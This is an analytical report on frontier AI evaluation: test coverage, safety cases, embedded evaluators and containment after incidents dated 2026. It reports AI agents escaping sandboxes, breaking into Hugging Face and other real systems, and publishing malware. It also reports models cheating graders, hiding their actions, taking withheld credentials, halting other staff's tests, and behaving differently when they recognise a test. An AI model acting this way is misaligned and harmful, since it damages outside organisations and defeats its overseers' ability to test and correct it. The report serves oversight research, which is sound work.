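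In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 exchanging messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from one of the internal-only models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

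The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Most already had the answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents also pooled discoveries and computing power across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, so a high score would have been poor evidence of what one copy of the model could do alone.

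### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environment.

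The models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had got into a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

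In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed, from January and involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, but it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

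### Harm before release, and harm from the tests

OpenAI had another incident in September, during a training run. A model used a misconfiguration to reach the live internet and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The table shows how long the developers took to discover each incident.

| Incident | What the developer was doing | Time until it knew |
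|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Testing before release | About seven months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three, April | Testing before release | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Testing a model it never meant to release | Nine days |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Training | 15 minutes |

Stein-Perlman's rule was to test for harmful action by the model itself before internal deployment. That assumes the test is safe to run. At Anthropic, harm occurred during the tests that were supposed to come before any harm. OpenAI's model was internal-only, so a rule to test before release would not have applied to it. A developer therefore needs containment and monitoring strong enough for a dangerous model before it knows whether its model is dangerous.

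Hacking tests are especially hazardous. They reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, as Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Misconfigured environments are not the only source of danger. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

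Testers also remove safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. After the July incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Large budgets create a similar conflict. They raise scores on hacking tests, but the agents behind the Hugging Face incident were using an exceptional amount of reasoning, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

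Tasks that a model cannot solve add to the danger. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Developers need tasks that earlier models failed in order to find out whether a new model is stronger, so it is better to confirm that each task has a solution than to drop the unsolved ones. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do this check.

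Spot checks are unlikely to catch behaviour this rare. Anthropic's July review found six runs among 141,006. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic's later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no further cases as severe.

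### Pauses and tighter controls

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

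OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Responders then have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computation used by the training and evaluation it covers.

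OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident to see whether the new system would have caught it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation, so the replay may overstate how well they work. The September incident is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

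However, monitors that read a model's reasoning can repeat its mistakes. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, caught such behaviour reliably.

Anthropic restarted its internal hacking tests fairly soon, and by 31 August it had resumed external ones as well. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

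- They keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- They first have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They state the limits of the exercise as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
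- They monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond the limits.

After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with no internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That month, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

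### What a developer loses when it stops testing

Stopping a test removes its danger, but the developer also loses what it would have learned. If it stops testing while training continues, the model may gain abilities that nobody has measured. Anthropic's external tests were paused for up to 39 days, long enough for task length to grow by about a quarter if it doubles every four months. Pausing training as well prevents this growth in the developer's own models, though not in its competitors'.

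In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission.

More secure tests can be less realistic. Criminals have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need an internet connection, and says it will work out with the testers whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

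Simulations avoid the danger, but models can recognize them, which makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

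Other failures appear only when people use a model for real work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. For Astra, it added a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

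A pause therefore does the least damage if the developer stops training and hazardous tests together and restarts the tests first. The first tests can be short and use tasks with known solutions, with staff watching. OpenAI did something similar in August when it prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments.

### Safety cases before a training run continues

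*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, focusing mainly on internal deployment.

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed going further. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and ideally it would be rigorous enough to count as a safety case. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

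1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
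4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, the company pauses every run it affects.

A safety case mainly changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's first policy, training continued unless a test raised an alarm. With a safety case, an inconclusive test is a reason to wait, because the team has not yet shown that the run is safe enough.

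The automatic pause might not have prevented the July incident, because staff responded to the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule would have been more useful, since it requires responders to show that an alert is false for the run to continue.

The case that a model will behave well depends heavily on its training material. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the version without that training did nothing as severe. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, and found problems in more than 10% of them. A safety case would need to include checks of the training environments, because a model can learn to cheat in training long before a test reveals it.

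It is harder to make the case that containment will hold. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Someone writing a safety case in June could have cited those tests in good faith. The safety case would have been stronger with an explanation of what would limit the damage if the sandbox failed.

A case based on today's checkpoint also has to include a forecast of what the model may learn before the next review. Abilities outside the training material are the hardest to forecast.

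The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. But by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

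### Evaluators placed inside companies

Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's proposal works for OpenAI. The proposal also gives auditors enough access to check a safety case. Anthropic went further in September, pledging to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same.

More companies have signed a weaker commitment. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord under which each company should work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test.

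Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments cover models in training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether it would notice. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

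This was still a pilot in early December. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR gets more access than outside testers usually do, but access for investigating past incidents is narrower than the standing access Anthropic pledged.

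With standing access to OpenAI's training records, an evaluator might have seen agents reaching the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the Hugging Face break-in began. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during training, a trend that cannot be seen by testing one finished version. Evaluators on site could also see which alerts staff dismissed and compare a safety case with what the company actually does.

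Investigators learn much less from a short visit after the event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the warning signs in May.

Access alone would not have been enough, though, because one of OpenAI's own teams had already seen some of those signs. Evaluators also need a quick way to reach somebody who can stop a run. The White House accord asks each company to have a board committee oversee auditors' reports. That is useful for lasting problems but probably too slow when agents can break into another company within days.

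Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

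These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so a reader might learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without being able to judge its reasons. The rule on employees matters most for decisions that left no written record, such as letting a run continue after an alert.

Evaluators would depend less on a company's goodwill if they had a fixed term that it could not cut short, or if several companies or a government funded them. Announcing each assessment in advance would prevent a company from withdrawing unnoticed, which was possible in METR's spring exercise. OpenAI has named its evaluators and Apollo has promised two reports, so outsiders would notice if either report did not appear.

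## What complete coverage would require

Even an evaluator with an employee's access has to choose what to test, because there are far more combinations of models, dates and risks than anyone can examine. Coverage is the share of these combinations for which a valid test result exists. It depends on five things:

- which models the developer tests, including internal models, checkpoints that a thief could take, and pairs of models that one person can use
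- which times the results apply to, from the first day a model could do harm until nobody can use it
- which risks the tests address
- how strong the elicitation is, compared with what an attacker, or the model itself, could achieve
- which conditions of use the tests reproduce, meaning the tools, permissions and safeguards that each group of users has

### How the number of tests multiplies

Suppose a developer has three models and wants to test for three risks on four dates a year. It uses two levels of elicitation (ordinary prompting, and fine-tuning with the best available tools) and has three conditions of use (for the public, vetted customers and staff). Complete coverage would take 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 216 tests. At a week per test, one team would need more than four years to do one year's testing.

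Most of these tests would add little, and the developer can leave them out if it accepts some assumptions.

| Shortcut | Full tests left | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | |
| Use only the strongest elicitation | 108 | No simpler method works better |
| Switch off safeguards and allow every tool | 36 | No real user can do more than the testers |
| Group the models, and test the strongest for each risk | 12 | Quick comparisons rank the models correctly |
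| Run full tests only after a trigger, here on two of the four dates | 6 | The developer notices every important change |

The developer still needs 36 quick screening tests, one for each combination of model, risk and date, but it can automate most of them. Switching off safeguards saves work only while the models are below the threshold. If they cross it for one risk, the developer has to test the safeguards for that risk under all three conditions of use, and the total rises from 6 to 10.

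If each of the four assumptions independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 81%. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify such assumptions and propose that outside experts review them.

Evaluators already use some of these shortcuts. METR classed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already assessed, after checking that nothing critical had changed in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools. Anthropic grouped snapshots of Mythos Preview. Because expert red-teaming and human trials took so long, it ran them on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to check that the released model had comparable abilities. As a further shortcut, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could simulate attacks periodically to estimate the overall risk from AI, and apply the result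 to representative models without repeating the simulation for every release.

### A measure of coverage in time

For one model and one risk, coverage in time is:

days in use with a valid result in force / total days in use

Suppose staff start using a model on day 0, its tests end on day 44, and the developer releases it on day 60. The developer has a valid test result for 16 of the 60 days before release, so coverage is 27%. If the tests took two weeks and started on day 0, coverage would be 46 of 60 days, or 77%. Coverage would reach 100% only if the tests finished before day 0.

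A result stops counting when it expires or when something important changes. If the developer gives the model new tools on day 50 and the tests did not account for them, coverage drops to 6 of 60 days, or 10%.

The starting date depends on the threat. For theft, it is the day the weights become worth stealing. If that day comes 40 days before internal use begins, 16 of the 100 days before release are covered.

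Counting every day equally can also mislead. If 10 people use the model until day 44 and 1,000 use it afterwards, a valid result covers 97% of use, measured in person-days. This figure is better for judging the risk of misuse by staff, since each extra user adds to that risk. It is less suited to the risk that a model escapes, which a few users may be enough to create. Developers should also report the figure separately for each risk, because an average could hide a risk that nobody had tested for until release.

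### Mythos Preview's first 42 days

Staff at Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and the model's test coverage over that time depends on which results count as valid. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, checking among other things whether the model failed dangerous-capability tests on purpose and whether it would steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Coverage for misalignment was 100% from the first day if this review counts, but zero if only a full published analysis counts, because Anthropic published none until the announcement.

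The review missed the most concerning behaviour, so the lower figure is closer to the truth. Early versions later obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, and in rare cases they hid what they had done. When asked to stop one evaluation, one version stopped every similar evaluation that other staff were running. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and that the short deadline had focused attention on blatant failures.

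More time would have helped only partly. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At one in a million, testers would have to read about three million ordinary transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Targeted tests can provoke a rare behaviour more often, but testers need to know what to look for. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for later models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots.

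### How long outside evaluators get

The Frontier Model Forum allows a few days to a couple of weeks for testing a single obstacle to an attack. Outside evaluators often get no more time than that for all their work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long evaluators had access to models. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but an AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so the figures in the table are provisional.

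| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks, including three of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
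| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 was that long, and the UK institute had three business days for Opus 4.6. The table includes only published durations, so it may not be typical of the industry. It is also too mixed to show a clear trend, though outside testers seem to have had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

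Three working days may be enough for automated comparisons with an earlier model, but they leave little time to follow up a surprising result or write a new test. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a lot of time.

Evaluators may also be able to test a model's abilities but not the product that people will use. OpenAI lists the UK institute as one of three outside organisations that tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified serious attempts to get round them.

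Access can also stop altogether. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's earlier results for Claude models could not replace that testing, because Mythos 5.1 was stronger than its predecessors on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

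### GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one test

An evaluator can have the right version of a model and still learn little from a test. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought when it tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

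The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If task length doubles every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. In the earlier safety buffer example, the danger level was 40 hours and the alarm was set at 14.5 hours. METR's usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the alarm, while either of the other two methods would put it well above the danger level.

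None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success can overstate the model's ability as a programmer, though finding hidden source code is a useful skill for a hacker. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

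METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on OpenAI's own results and on the assumption that progress continues smoothly, and the test was meant to check both independently.

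Tasks that are harder to cheat on might have solved this problem, but an earlier start would not have. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Anthropic dealt with a milder case during its tests of Mythos Preview. When asked to speed up a program, the model moved the work outside the part the test timed. In a forecasting task, it found the data Anthropic would use to grade its answer and trained on them. Anthropic left the invalid runs out of the scores and had people check the best remaining runs.

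### Tests that models already pass

A developer that wants to show a model lacks an ability needs a test the model can fail. Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for four and eight hours of human work on every AI research task Anthropic reported results for. Anthropic had stopped reporting tasks with a fixed maximum score because they no longer distinguished between recent models. It also left out chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated.

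Its general index had a similar problem. Most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

Without hard enough tests, Anthropic relied more on its staff's opinions. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. It described staff reports as inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable.

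Once a test is saturated, the developer has to write harder tasks, because running the same test more often adds no coverage. The developer also has to check that each new task can be solved and still measures a dangerous capability. This work can take longer than running the test, so it needs to start before the current model passes the old tasks.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong method, as in the hacking tests that Project Naptime repeated with better elicitation.

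Models can also learn within a single conversation. A model that narrowly fails every step of a dangerous task may look safe, yet it might become capable of the task after reading a few examples or correcting its own mistakes.

The list of risks may also be incomplete. For example, a language model trained on genomes as well as text might identify a biological threat that no expert has considered. Testing more often would not solve this problem, because testers cannot write a task for a danger they have not imagined.

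In their earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They are more hopeful about these assumptions when the risk is misuse, as they are with their assumptions about future models.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every route to harm | Possible if they know all the routes attackers could find | Harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
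| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | Possible with enough expert knowledge | Unclear, because a model may not need the skill in the test |
| Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Possible if they have better access than attackers | Unclear, because they must get close to the model's true limit |

Even the hopeful column describes only what good testers could achieve in principle. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important routes to harm or fail to draw out abilities that attackers could use. They also doubt that testers can match a well-resourced government, whose abilities are secret.

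Their claim that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities is strictly true, but the same is true of most safety testing. No number of crash tests proves that a car will protect its passengers in every accident. Engineers accept this because they understand the physics well enough to predict what happens between the cases they test. Nobody understands language models that well, so the objection is stronger for AI, though it weakens when a model falls far short of a dangerous task despite serious elicitation by several independent teams.

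### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or fail on purpose. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The company thinks this rate is low enough that, with its other evidence, it has a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling. In a few training runs, the model also reasoned, without writing it down, about how a grader would mark its work.

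Later models have raised similar concerns. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

Fine-tuning can sometimes make a model show an ability it has been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of the right answers. Testers can supply them for known kinds of software flaw, but not for a kind that only the model has discovered.

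Better behaviour can be as ambiguous as a fall in recorded incidents. OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misalignment too. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot resolve this ambiguity, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

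### The value of incomplete tests

Testing can change a release decision despite these limits. The evidence on Mythos Preview was incomplete, but tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore kept it from general release and offered it to a small number of partners for defensive work.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability and a test detects 14 of them. If the developer withholds those 14, then 6 of the 86 models it releases (7%) are dangerous. If safeguards on every released model also prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm falls from that of 20 unprotected dangerous models to that of 0.6. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a model that can hide an ability from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

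The safeguards in this example do not depend on the test result. Anthropic took this approach to known biological weapons with Mythos Preview, and later with Opus 5. When protections are already in place, Anthropic may examine the threshold question in less detail. This frees time to test the safeguards, which Anthropic then relies on more heavily.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach to timing, in which some developers put in safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish the detailed tests while a limited group uses the model. In the 60-day example, these safeguards could protect the first 44 days, although no valid test result would apply yet.

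Assuming the worst has drawbacks, however. Filters block some legitimate researchers, and OpenAI reports that monitoring all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment takes significant computing power. The approach also suits some risks better than others. A developer can block most questions about dangerous pathogens and still have a useful product, but it cannot stop a model from doing AI research if it built the model for that purpose. It also cannot write specific filters for dangers that nobody has thought of, so for those it has to rely on limits to access, secure computing environments and monitoring for unusual behaviour of any kind.
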